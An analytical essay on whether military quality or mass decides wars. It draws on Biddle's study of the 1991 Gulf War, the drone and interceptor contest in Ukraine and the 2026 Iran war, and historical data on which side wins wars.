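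The coalition did not destroy the whole Iraqi army. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Saddam’s Elite in the Meat Grinder* reports that significant parts of the Republican Guard got home and cites an estimate that the Guard had as many as 600 T-72 tanks after the war.

Biddle set out to explain why fewer than one in 3,000 coalition soldiers died, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its rapid victory over its Arab neighbours in 1967.

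### The air campaign

Many accounts credit the coalition's victory mainly to air power. The military historian Adrian Lewis writes in *The Persian Gulf War* that air power won the war. Coalition aircraft crippled Iraq's air defences within days, then attacked its troops for more than a month with almost no opposition.

Precision weapons took time to become effective against an army spread out in the desert. *Airpower against an Army* (Andrews, 1998) explains that early raids on the Republican Guard achieved little. American commanders then introduced six new methods in a single week. In one, which crews called "tank plinking", F-111s and F-15Es destroyed individual tanks with guided bombs. Even so, fewer than one in ten of the bombs the coalition dropped in the war were guided.

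*The Measure of Airpower* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1998) puts Iraq's armour losses before the ground attack at two-thirds. The Survey's figures are lower, at about 48 per cent of tanks and 30 per cent of troop carriers, or about 40 per cent of the two combined. The Republican Guard lost less than 24 per cent of its tanks.

The political scientist Daryl Press argued in 2001 that the bombing had not seriously weakened Iraq's ability to fight. As the blog post *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007) summarises his case, the Iraqis could still move, communicate and supply their troops, their best units fought bravely, and enough armour survived for a strong defence. The post replies that 40 per cent is a heavy loss for an already outclassed army, and that the front-line infantry, which suffered the worst of the bombing, fled or surrendered in large numbers. Iraq also announced its withdrawal from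 Kuwait before the main tank battles began.

Press is more convincing about the Guard than about the front line. After the ground attack started, Iraq moved about five divisions, with some 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles, into the path of VII Corps. American plans for Europe had relied on air power to stop this kind of movement.

Biddle compares these troops with the Arab armies of 1967, whose 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks. At that rate, 1,200 Iraqi vehicles would have destroyed 160 coalition vehicles. The whole Iraqi army destroyed about 40. Bombing had reduced the number of Iraqi vehicles, but the survivors also did only about a quarter of the damage their numbers would suggest. That shortfall is much smaller than the tenfold difference in death rates and therefore easier to explain.

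### Thermal sights and better tanks

Another explanation is that coalition tanks could see and shoot further. A thermal sight forms an image from heat, so it works at night and through dust. The American M1A1 tank had one, while Iraqi crews had ordinary optical sights. The M1A1's 120 mm gun fired depleted uranium rounds that could destroy a tank at 3,000 metres, and Iraqi guns seldom penetrated its frontal armour.

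Biddle doubts that better weapons alone explain the result. The US Marines fought mostly in M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, without thermal sights or the newer gun of the army's M1A1, yet they lost fewer tanks than the army did. Thousands of thinly armoured vehicles also fought at close range and survived. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, units with M1A1s had fought hundreds of mock battles against a resident force that imitated Soviet-equipped opponents, and had almost always lost.

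Both comparisons suggest that who used the equipment mattered a great deal, though both are imperfect. The Marines estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed on their front were empty, and a tank without thermal sights is good enough against a target that cannot shoot back. The resident force in California fights on the same ground all year and knows it far better than its visitors do.

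### The Battle of 73 Easting

Biddle's own explanation is that technology magnified a gap in skill. Mistakes are much more dangerous against modern weapons than they were against older ones, and the Iraqis made many. His main example is the Battle of 73 Easting on 26 February, in which part of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard's Tawakalna division during a sandstorm.

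The Iraqis had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand marked the tanks' positions on the flat desert and did not stop American rounds. The Iraqis also laid no systematic minefields and made little use of artillery. Their forward observation posts sent no warning before the Americans destroyed them, and nobody took the silence as a sign of attack.

American crews, by contrast, kept a tight formation through the storm and hit with 182 of the 215 shots they fired. One company-sized unit of nine tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. Over the whole battle, the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles and about 600 men killed or wounded. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

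The Americans were outnumbered at the Battle of 73 Easting, with 65 tanks and Bradleys against 91 Iraqi tanks and infantry vehicles (Christenson and Zirkle, 1992, *73 Easting Battle Replication*). Under Lanchester's square law, each American vehicle had to be about twice as effective as an Iraqi one for the two sides to be evenly matched. To destroy all 91 Iraqi vehicles while losing only one, each would have had to be 64 times as effective.

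Guns and sights alone probably did not give an advantage of that size, because many of the Iraqi vehicles were not fighting. Weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews that aircraft aimed at vehicles, so they spent much of their time in shelters nearby. When the first tanks blew up, many crews thought it was another air raid and stayed under cover. In one sector, the Americans saw no return fire for 18 minutes. Air power thus helped win the battle even though bombs had destroyed few of the tanks, but only because the Iraqis had failed to post a working guard.

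### Replaying the battle by computer

Researchers surveyed the battlefield soon after the fighting and interviewed the American crews. According to *73 Easting* (Orlansky and Thorpe, 1992), no earlier battle had been recorded in greater detail. These records let analysts replay the battle in Janus, a US Army computer model that tracks each vehicle, and change one condition at a time.

In the replay that Christenson and Zirkle built, thermal sights had a range of about 1,500 metres or more through the storm, and optical sights had a range of 400 metres. Vehicle losses, averaged over three runs, were close to the real ones. The simulated tanks fired nearly four times as many rounds as the real ones, partly because the model had no data on depleted uranium ammunition.

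Biddle then used Janus to test his theory. His starting case included thermal sights, air supremacy and two Iraqi mistakes (the poor positions and the lack of warning). He modeled air supremacy mainly by keeping Iraqi crews out of their vehicles.

| Change from the real battle | American vehicles lost, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqi vehicles properly dug in | 5 |
| Iraqis warned of the attack | about 2 |
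| Iraqi vehicles dug in and Iraqis warned | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | 16 |
| No thermal sights, and Iraqis warned | 39 |
| No thermal sights and no air supremacy | 40 |
| American formation strung out | more than 25 |

With all their technology, the Americans won with few losses as long as the Iraqis made at least one of the two mistakes. When the Iraqis made neither, American losses rose to more than 70 per cent of the force, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. A properly dug-in tank stays below ground level until its commander sees a target, so the attackers' thermal sights cannot detect it at long range, and the fight starts at a distance where both sides can see each other.

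The value of thermal sights depended on how well the Iraqis fought. Without the sights, the Americans lost 14 more vehicles when the Iraqis made both mistakes, but about 37 more when the Iraqis had been warned. Removing air supremacy as well, while the Iraqis still made both mistakes, raised American losses from 16 to 40. Lanchester's equations cannot represent this kind of interaction because they give each side a fixed quality per unit.

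In the case with almost 50 losses, correcting the two mistakes turned the Iraqis into an almost faultless army with Iraqi equipment, because Janus gives every crew American standards of gunnery and coordination unless the analyst specifies otherwise. The result therefore does not mean that a few days of digging and a working radio would have saved the Tawakalna division.

The result also depends on how the Iraqi tanks dig in. When the US Army ran its own version of the simulation, with the tanks in simpler positions that left their turrets always exposed, American losses stayed close to those in Biddle's cases where only one Iraqi mistake was corrected. Biddle also kept the Americans on their historical routes in every case. Real commanders who had lost ten vehicles would probably have stopped and called for artillery or for the heavier divisions behind them, so his highest loss figures may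 be too high. The pattern in the table is more reliable than the exact numbers.

### Biddle's critics

Press had already challenged Biddle in 1997. *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997) describes the exchange from Biddle's side. Press argued that the coalition had more advantages than it needed, and that either superior skill or technology alone would have been enough. He cited the Burqan oil field as evidence for skill, because marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi counterattack there without loss. His evidence for technology was Wadi al-Batin, where M1A1 tanks won at short range, without much benefit from their long-range sights.

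Biddle replied that Burqan was mostly a defensive battle, and that defenders have often held off clumsy attacks with few losses. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi T-72s scored between four and 11 hits in total at very close range, so the battle is weak evidence of how the M1A1 would fare against good gunners. The Iraqis still destroyed four M1A1s there by hitting them in the side or rear, where the armour is thinner.

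Biddle and Press were partly answering different questions. Biddle wanted to explain an exceptionally low loss rate, and his combination of causes is a persuasive explanation of it, while Press wanted to explain a lopsided victory. The coalition would quite likely have won easily with either advantage alone, though with more deaths, and Biddle's simulations of one battle do not refute that.

Other critics thought Biddle had overstated the importance of 73 Easting. Thomas Keaney argued that it was one of the few places where the Iraqis had massed for a defence, and that bombing had caused much of their incompetence. Biddle answered that the Iraqi brigade there was a small part of the force that blocked VII Corps, and that the other battles had similar results. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked a Guard brigade of roughly equal size and killed 340 Iraqis in 40 minutes without losing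 anyone. He also pointed out that the Iraqi army had fought hardly any better against Iran in the 1980s, when it faced no serious threat from the air.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts instead attributed the result to "situation awareness", meaning coalition commanders had a much better picture of the battlefield. Biddle objected that they had not defined this clearly enough to test, and that the Iraqis surprised the coalition at both Burqan and Khafji and lost anyway. Knowing where the enemy is seems to be part of what skilled troops get from good sensors, so the two explanations are closer than they appear in the exchange.

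In his reply, Biddle suspected that the Iraqis would have done about as badly with American equipment if they had used it with no more skill. On this view, the coalition needed weapons deadly enough to exploit Iraqi mistakes and crews good enough to use them, but it did not need a lead in technology. Buying better weapons would then do little for an army that trains badly. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) argues that Chinese military studies of the war largely missed this point and drew lessons mainly about technology and getting different services to fight together.

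### A short war against a much poorer country

The coalition had both quality and mass, so the war did not test one against the other. It outnumbered the Iraqis overall on every estimate, and the American economy alone was dozens of times the size of Iraq's. That wealth paid for training areas and practice ammunition as well as tanks and aircraft, so the gap in skill came partly from the gap in resources. In battles such as 73 Easting, a smaller force did beat a larger one, but the smaller force had fresh divisions behind it and the coalition controlled the air.

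The war also did not test what happens when good weapons run out. It lasted only six weeks, so the outcome depended almost entirely on the weapons each side had at the start. The coalition never exhausted its stocks, and its losses were too small for replacements to matter. By contrast, years of losses had ended Japan's advantage in pilots.

Iraq could not attack the factories that made coalition weapons. It fired missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel but could not reach the United States, and it did little to disrupt the six months the coalition spent unloading its equipment. The Soviet Union, Iraq's main arms supplier, supported an international embargo that cut off those supplies.

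The Soviet Union would have been a harder opponent than Iraq. It had nuclear weapons, a large air force and its own arms industry, and it could have attacked the ports and airfields through which American reinforcements reached Europe. No one knows how well Soviet crews would have fought, and if Biddle is right, much of the result would have depended on that.

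## Cheap drones and costly interceptors in Ukraine and Iran, 2022 to 2026

The coalition dropped mostly unguided bombs on Iraq in 1991. Accurate weapons have since become far cheaper, and two recent wars show what happens when countries can buy them in large numbers. Both pit a great power against a smaller opponent. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026.

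The American political scientist Michael Horowitz calls the large-scale use of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons "precise mass". Horowitz and Kahn, in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, give the example of the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that can fly up to 2,000 kilometres and explodes on its target. It costs $20,000 to $50,000, a fraction of the price of a cruise missile. Russia and the United States now both build drones of this design.

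Davis traces the fall in cost to commercial electronics. A satellite navigation receiver costs 0.13 per cent of what it did in 1980 and weighs about 0.03 per cent as much, and smartphones have made cameras and motion sensors similarly cheap. Soviet tank factories in 1942 gave up quality to get quantity, but a drone maker can now build large numbers of weapons without making them crude, because the same inexpensive chip can go in every drone.

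### Shells and small drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine was largely an artillery war for its first two years, and Russia had more shells. NATO officials estimated in early 2024 that Russia was making about 250,000 a month, while the United States and Europe together could make about 100,000 for Ukraine. By late 2025 the United States alone was making 50,000 a month, according to Davis.

Ukraine made up part of the difference with drones. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, estimate that Ukraine made four million drones and other robotic systems in 2025 and was on course to make five to six million in 2026. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister said in June 2026 that the industry could make 20 million a year if allies paid for them.

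Most of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target by watching video from the drone's camera. Davis calculates that one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, costs as much as 130 FPV drones. If only one drone in ten hits its target, the price of one Javelin still buys 13 hits.

Ukraine's economy is only about the 57th largest in the world, so its drone output does not reflect great industrial strength at home. Much of the work is assembly in small workshops, which Russian strikes have not shut down. In the first year of the war, nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components, and about 38 per cent still did in 2025. Russia also buys drone parts and materials from China, so some of the industrial mass behind both sides is Chinese.

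Ukrainian drone makers also change their designs constantly, sometimes within weeks of a request from the front. Frequent design changes slowed German arms factories in the Second World War, but they disrupt production much less when the product is a simple frame with standard parts and new software.

Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, reports in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that drone units make up 20 per cent of Ukraine's forces and inflict more than 80 per cent of Russian casualties. Nobody outside the armed forces can easily check the casualty figure, but Horowitz and colleagues give a similar range of 75 to 85 per cent for casualties near the front.

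### Russia's long-range drones and Ukraine's interceptors

Russia had more success with quantity at long range. It launched nearly 55,000 Shahed-type drones and decoys in 2025, five times as many as in 2024, according to Zaichenko's *Evolution of threat*. Ukraine destroyed 85.8 per cent of them.

| Month | Shahed-type drones and decoys launched at Ukraine |
|---|---|
| Average month of 2025 | about 4,600 |
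| December 2025 | 5,131 |
| January 2026 | about 4,400 |
| April 2026 | 6,583 |
| November 2026 (night attacks only) | 6,421 |

*December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) gives the December figure, and *Ukraine’s energy system remains Russia’s primary target in air attacks* (Yemets and Pohorilov, 2026) reports the January one, which comes from British intelligence. The April figure is from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*, and the November one is from *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026). About a third of the drones in April and two-fifths in December were decoys, which Russia sends to use up Ukrainian ammunition.

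Russia said it aimed to make as many as 1,000 strike drones a day in 2026. It launched about 214 a night in November, including decoys, so it was either building a very large stockpile or falling well short of that target.

Sending more drones at once did not help Russia much. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, found that Russia sent fewer waves of over 400 drones in early 2026 than in the previous autumn, and suggests that the largest waves were no better at getting past Ukraine's defences.

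Ukraine's main innovation was the interceptor drone, a small, fast aircraft that chases and destroys Shaheds. It is commonly quoted at around $2,000. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptors flew nearly 55 per cent more missions in March than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week of May, but its attacks then fell noticeably.

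Russia responded by fitting jet engines to its drones, which made them faster and harder to intercept. Launches of jet-powered drones rose from about 350 in June to more than 2,730 in September. Myronyshena (2026) reports in *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* that Ukraine stopped only about 55 per cent of them in September. The forecast in the title came from Ukraine's prime minister and looks too high, since Owl Insight's figures imply about 2,800 jet-powered drones in November's night attacks.

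Ukraine's defences had partly caught up with Russia's jet drones by the end of November. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, reports from General Staff figures that Ukraine stopped 77 per cent of the jets and 91 per cent of the other drones between 22 and 28 November. A jet was therefore about two and a half times as likely to get through, which makes it the better purchase for Russia if it carries a similar warhead and costs less than two and a half times as much.

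Russia launched about 40 per cent more drones in November 2026 than in an average month of 2025, but the number that got through Ukraine's defences rose by about 75 per cent, from roughly 650 to 1,140. Some of these were decoys, and the November count excludes daytime attacks.

### Ukraine's attacks on Russia, and the front

Ukraine now seems to launch more drones than Russia. The Russian defence ministry claims to have shot down more than 122,000 drones between January and November 2026, according to Kommersant's count in *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). The claimed daily average rose from 118 at the start of the year to 537 in November. Nobody has verified these claims, and the ministry has an interest in reporting large numbers.

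Ukrainian drones typically carry about 50 kilograms of explosive. One recent attack hit a refinery in Omsk, about 2,500 kilometres from the border. ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026) cites the air defence specialist Thomas Withington's rule of thumb that 10 per cent of drones get through. If so, and if Russia shot down the 15,800 drones it claims for November, about 1,750 got through that month. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) reports that the month's attacks affected plants with around 60 per cent of Russia's refining capacity. The capacity lost was probably smaller, because a refinery can often keep running after one unit burns.

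The advantage on the ground has shifted between Russia and Ukraine more than once. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (August 2025) found that Russian drones were hitting troops and supplies behind the front and helping Russia to advance. In *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war* (December 2025), Kirichenko thought that Russia had taken the lead.

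Two months later Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days. It also restricted Russia's use of Starlink, the American satellite internet service that Russian operators had used to steer long-range drones. By May Ukrainian drones were disrupting Russian supply routes from Luhansk to Crimea, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 31, 2026* (2026). One Ukrainian corps said it could hit traffic in towns 50 to 90 kilometres behind the front.

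At the end of November 2026 the front was barely moving. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) gave an 80 to 95 per cent chance that Russia's autumn offensive in the eastern Donbas region had run its course. Russia lost a net seven square kilometres there in the last week of the month, its sixth weekly loss in a row, but gained 14 north and north-east of Kharkiv. Ukraine gained nothing that week. American-mediated talks earlier in the month, the first in nine months, had made little progress.

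Drones help explain the stalemate. Davis and Zagorodnyuk both describe a wide zone on each side of the front line in which drones quickly find and attack any large group of soldiers. Russia has responded by sending men forward a few at a time. Under the square law, a larger army gains an advantage by concentrating its fire, but that advantage shrinks if it cannot gather its soldiers in one place.

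### The 2026 war with Iran

The first American and Israeli campaign against Iran lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. A second agreement collapsed in the summer, and The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026) shows the war still going on in late November.

Iran fired ballistic missiles and thousands of drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. Drones made up about 71 per cent of recorded strikes on the Gulf states in the first week, according to Fareed Zakaria's *Iran and the new arithmetic of war*. The United Arab Emirates alone reported 1,422 drones and 246 missiles in eight days.

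The UAE's earlier count, to 2 March, was 689 drones and 182 missiles. Comparing the two counts shows how the attack changed:

| Average per day, against the UAE | First three days | Next five days |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 61 | 13 |
| Drones | 230 | 147 |

Missile attacks fell by about four-fifths and drone attacks by about a third. Horowitz and Kahn report that American and Israeli forces were systematically destroying Iran's missile launchers, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Iran may also have been saving missiles or aiming them elsewhere. Precision strikes seem to have sharply reduced missile attacks, which were the hardest to stop, but they did less against drones and did not end the war.

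Defending against these attacks used up interceptors far faster than factories could replace them. The table combines estimates of missile use from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, with production figures and replacement dates from Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. Patriot and THAAD are ground-based interceptors, and Tomahawk and JASSM are long-range cruise missiles.

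| | Used by US forces in the 39 days | Recent output per year | Time to restore the pre-war stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 1,060–1,430 | about 650 | three years or more |
| THAAD | 190–290 | 96 | until the end of 2029 |
| Tomahawk | more than 1,000 | under 200 | until late 2030 |
| JASSM | more than 1,100 | nearly 500 | up to a year |

The United States fired 27 to 37 Patriot interceptors a day, while the factory made fewer than two, half of them for other countries. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, reports that American forces used 45 to 61 per cent of the stock. After further fighting, between 759 and 827 were left by late July, about a third of the pre-war number, according to CSIS estimates in *Stars and Stripes* (2026).

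The THAAD figures are less certain. CSIS initially assumed a pre-war stock of about 360 interceptors. In July it put the pre-war stock at 452, with 234 to 278 remaining, so US forces had used roughly 40 to 50 per cent. But Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026) cites a CNN report that nearly 80 per cent had gone. Cheap drones did not directly cause this depletion, because THAAD is designed to stop ballistic missiles.

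JASSM stocks will recover much sooner than Tomahawk stocks because the US Air Force had been buying nearly 500 JASSMs a year for a decade, while Tomahawk orders had averaged 86 a year. The Pentagon has since asked for 785 Tomahawks and 3,203 Patriots in a single budget, but the first of the new Patriots will not arrive until May 2029. Park writes that the constraint is now time, since Congress is willing to pay. He judges that the United States has enough missiles for any plausible course of the war with Iran, and that the risk is a war with China before stocks recover.

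### What an interception costs

Horowitz and Kahn compare the price of the Shahed with that of two American interceptors, the Patriot at about $4 million and the Coyote, a small anti-drone missile, at $125,000. The cost-exchange ratio, the defender's spending divided by the attacker's, depends on which one the defender uses. These figures assume that every shot hits:

| Interceptor | Price | Ratio against a $20,000 drone | Ratio against a $50,000 drone |
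|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | about $2,000 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Patriot | $4 million | 200 | 80 |

Even if Ukraine needs three interceptor drones for each Shahed, it spends less on them than Russia spends on the Shahed. A defender with only Patriots spends at least 80 times as much as the attacker.

These ratios leave out the value of what the drone would have hit. If an interceptor costs C and has a chance p of stopping a drone that would do damage D, firing it saves money when

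p × D > C

If a $4 million Patriot has a 90 per cent chance of stopping a drone, it is worth firing when the drone would do more than about $4.4 million of damage. Many power stations, radars and refineries are worth far more than that. People's lives count too, and one drone attack early in the war killed six American service members.

Suppose Iran launches 1,000 drones at $35,000 each, for a total of $35 million, and each would do an average of $1 million of damage if it got through. Stopping them all with Coyotes would cost $125 million. Although the defender would spend 3.6 times as much as Iran, it would avoid $1 billion of damage and be $875 million better off. Stopping them all with Patriots would cost $4 billion, four times the damage avoided.

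Scarcity raises the damage a drone must threaten to justify firing a Patriot at it. A Patriot fired at a drone is not available for a ballistic missile, and CSIS analysts see no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD for stopping those missiles. If there is an even chance that the defender will later need this Patriot against a missile that would do $30 million of damage, keeping it is worth an expected $15 million. Firing it at a drone then makes sense only if the drone threatens more than $15 million of damage, instead of $4.4 million.

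The ratio also means little unless we know what each side can afford. The American economy is dozens of times the size of Iran's, so the United States could for a long time spend several times as much to shoot down each drone as Iran spends to build it. Between two countries of similar wealth, a ratio of 3.6 would be a serious problem for the defender.

### How far mass has returned

Zagorodnyuk makes the strongest claim for mass. After 1991, Western armed forces bought small numbers of expensive, accurate weapons and relied on controlling the air. He argues that cheap drones undermine this approach because an air force can control the air at high altitude and still be unable to stop low-flying drones. The fighting in Iran partly supports his argument, since Iran kept launching drones while American and Israeli aircraft bombed it. So does an incident in September 2025, when 19 Russian drones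 entered Polish airspace and NATO spent far more stopping them than they cost.

Ukraine is a weaker test of what drones would do against a strong air force. The Institute for the Study of War points out that dense air defences had kept both sides from using crewed aircraft to attack supplies and reserves behind the front. Drones partly filled that gap.

Where crewed aircraft can operate, they still deliver far more explosive than drones. Russian aircraft drop glide bombs, which have wings and guidance kits, from a safe distance behind the front. h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) reports more than 1,600 of them in one week of November. Even if each weighed only 250 kilograms, as a small one does, together they would weigh 400 tonnes. The 325 or so drones that Ukraine failed to stop that week carried perhaps 30 tonnes of warheads,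 if none was a decoy. However, drones can reach cities far beyond the range of these bombs. Zagorodnyuk also counts the bombs as precise mass, because a guidance kit makes a cheap bomb accurate.

Small drones also depend on expensive or sophisticated systems to find their targets. Ukraine's Delta network combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers on one map, so a simple drone often only has to fly the last stage of an attack. Much of the drone's apparent accuracy comes from this network and from skilled pilots. Zagorodnyuk himself thinks fully autonomous weapons are still immature and often perform below expectations.

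Electronic warfare can make thousands of drones useless at once by jamming the link to their pilots. Both sides have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Ukraine also has a guidance module, the TFL-1, that can finish an attack on its own after a person has chosen the target. When Ukrainian strikes destroy Russian jammers and radars, ordinary drones can fly further. A few well-chosen hits on scarce equipment therefore make the whole stock of cheap weapons more useful.

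Both mass and quality mattered in Russia's long-range drone campaign. Launching drones in larger waves did little to raise the proportion that got through, while fitting them with jet engines raised it considerably. But better engines on a handful of drones would have achieved little, and by September Russia was launching more than 600 jet-powered drones a week. Ukraine's response likewise depended on a new design that its factories could make in bulk.

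### The American response

American engineers took apart the Shahed-136, an attack drone that had troubled the United States, and developed a copy called the LUCAS. It went through the Pentagon's purchasing system in 18 months, reached American forces in the Middle East in December 2025, and flew its first combat missions in the opening attacks on Iran. On 24 November 2026 Iran claimed to have shot one down near the Strait of Hormuz.

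Larger orders have followed. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to buy 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles, according to Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026). The Pentagon also plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command.

American production of cheap drones is still small by Ukrainian standards. By June 2026, the Pentagon had ordered 22,320 through its main programme for them, but manufacturers had shipped fewer than 3,000, less than Ukraine was making every day. Horowitz and Kahn estimated in March that the United States was spending less than 0.5 per cent of its defence budget on fielding weapons of this kind.

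## What decided the cases, and what statistics on past wars add

The drone wars have no winner yet. In three of the six earlier contests, the side that could build more won: Britain in the battleship race, the Soviet Union against Germany, and the United States against Japan. The side with better technology and a richer economy won the Cold War and the Gulf War. The remaining case involves two new weapons. The V-2 changed almost nothing, and the atomic bomb hastened the end of a war that the United States had already largely won through industrial production.

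The table compares the cases on five conditions that might explain these results. It lists the V-2 and the atomic bomb separately because they had little in common.

| | Length | Quality gap | Time the rival needed to copy or respond | Better weapon available in quantity? | Could the enemy attack the factories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1906–14 | eight years, without fighting | large between new and old ships, small between British and German ones | about three years | yes, within limits set by guns and armour | no |
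| Soviet Union and Germany, 1941–45 | four years | moderate in tanks, and it changed sides | about two years | T-34 yes, Panther and Tiger too few | yes, on both sides |
| United States and Japan, 1941–45 | under four years | Japanese lead at first, American lead from 1943 | Japan never caught up | yes | only Japan's |
| V-2, 1944–45 | months | no defence against it, but poor accuracy | no copy during the war | thousands, at great cost | yes, until production moved underground |
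| Atomic bomb, 1945–49 | four years of monopoly | very large | four years | slowly, about 170 bombs by the end of 1949 | no |
| Cold War | about four decades | small in tanks and missiles, large in electronics | four years for the bomb, never for computers | nuclear weapons yes, precision weapons only late | only at the risk of nuclear war |
| Gulf War, 1991 | six weeks | very large, in skill as well as weapons | no time to respond | enough for six weeks | only Iraq's |
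| Drones, 2022–26 | nearly five years in Ukraine, nine months in Iran | small and always changing | weeks to months | drones yes, Patriots no | yes, except American ones |

### Where the cases agree

Production mattered most when losses were large compared with opening stocks, as they were in both four-year wars but not in 1991, when the coalition lost 15 tanks. The battleship race also fits this pattern, even though there was no fighting, because the Dreadnought devalued older ships and both navies had to build new fleets.

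A lead in a single weapon rarely lasted. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) records when each country first used 29 kinds of weapon, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone. Even the quickest countries lagged the first user by five to ten years on average. Countries adopted a weapon about two and a half to five years sooner if they were at war during its first ten years, and three to seven years sooner if a neighbour already had it. The data leave out warships and nuclear weapons, but by this standard Germany was quick to copy the dreadnought and the Soviet Union was quick to copy the atomic bomb. The American lead in computers lasted much longer because it rested on a whole industry instead of one design.

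Better weapons also made little difference until their owners could build enough of them, as Germany found with the Me 262 jet and the Type XXI submarine. Two atomic bombs destroyed two cities, but only a huge industry could make them. Quantity was little help without skill, as the Red Army found in 1941.

Every winner had factories that the enemy could not reach or did not dare to attack. This pattern may reflect American circumstances more than war in general, because the United States was a main participant in five of the seven cases and supplied the Soviet Union in a sixth. It had a huge industry, high productivity and an ocean on either side, so it is hard to tell from these cases which advantage mattered most.

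### Where they conflict

Longer contests do not always favour the side with more factories. That side won the two four-year wars, but the side with more steel and tanks lost the Cold War, which lasted ten times as long.

One explanation is that growth rates matter more the longer a contest lasts. If one economy grows 1 percentage point a year faster than another, it gains about 4 per cent on its rival in four years and nearly 50 per cent in forty. In a four-year war, a government can outweigh the 4 per cent gain by moving resources out of civilian use, as the Soviet Union did between 1940 and 1942. It cannot repeat that every few years for four decades. Without heavy fighting in the Cold War, the Soviet Union also had no chance to wear down an opponent with its stock of tanks.

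The cases also give mixed evidence on wealth. GDP times GDP per person, the shortcut for net resources, put the United States well ahead in the Cold War. Applied to the Eastern Front in 1942, it wrongly predicts a German advantage. Germany's economy was then one and a half times the size of the Soviet economy and supported fewer people, so its score was more than 2.25 times as high. Germany was also fighting Britain and the United States, and the richer coalition won the war as a whole. But in 1942 the Soviet Union outproduced Germany largely by itself, despite being poorer.

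### Picking the winners from 1816 to 2010

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley tested how often three measures of power predicted the winners of 54 wars and 276 lesser disputes between 1816 and 2010.

| Share of winners picked correctly | Wars | Lesser disputes |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% |
| CINC | 70% | 64% |
| GDP times GDP per person | 78% | 70% |

All three measures do better than the roughly 50 per cent expected from a coin toss, and the one that accounts for efficiency does best in both columns.

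Multiplying GDP by GDP per person gives only a small lead in the wars, since ten percentage points of 54 wars is about five wars. Even if it corrected five wrong predictions from GDP alone and introduced no new ones, which is the most favourable case, luck could explain the difference, because five coin tosses all land the same way about once in 16 tries. The lead of about 17 disputes is harder to put down to luck, but the 276 disputes are not 276 separate tests, because the same countries have repeated disputes. *Who Wins Wars?* (Federle, Rohner and Schularick, 2025) used a similar set of 742 disputes, which involved only 226 pairs of countries.

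Governments also choose which wars to fight. A country that expects to lose may give way before fighting starts, so its weakness never enters the data. Hariri and Wingender find that the country that started a war won 70 per cent of the time, counting a draw as half a win. Their sample of 103 wars differs from Beckley's, but predicting that the attacker would win was about as accurate as predicting from the simpler measures, GDP and CINC.

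The test also leaves out wars between coalitions, including both world wars. Great powers mobilised most completely in these wars, which matter most for comparing industrial mass with quality.

Wealth and victory may also share a cause. Federle and colleagues point out that an incompetent government could both hold back the economy and lose wars. To get round this, they looked at changes in world commodity prices between 1977 and 2013. A rise in the oil price gives an exporter money that has little to do with how well it is governed. When one country's windfall exceeded its opponent's by 10 per cent of GDP, its chance of winning instead of drawing rose by 3.2 percentage points. Only about a tenth of such windfalls reached military budgets, so each extra dollar of military spending probably had a much larger effect than each dollar of windfall.

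The study's example is the conflict between Libya and Chad. Libya did well around 1980, when oil was expensive, and lost in 1987, after the price collapsed. France also helped Chad, so the case illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it. Only 1.4 per cent of the disputes in the sample were full-scale wars. The study is still the best evidence here that money causes victory, but it cannot separate the effect of mass from that of quality, because money buys both.

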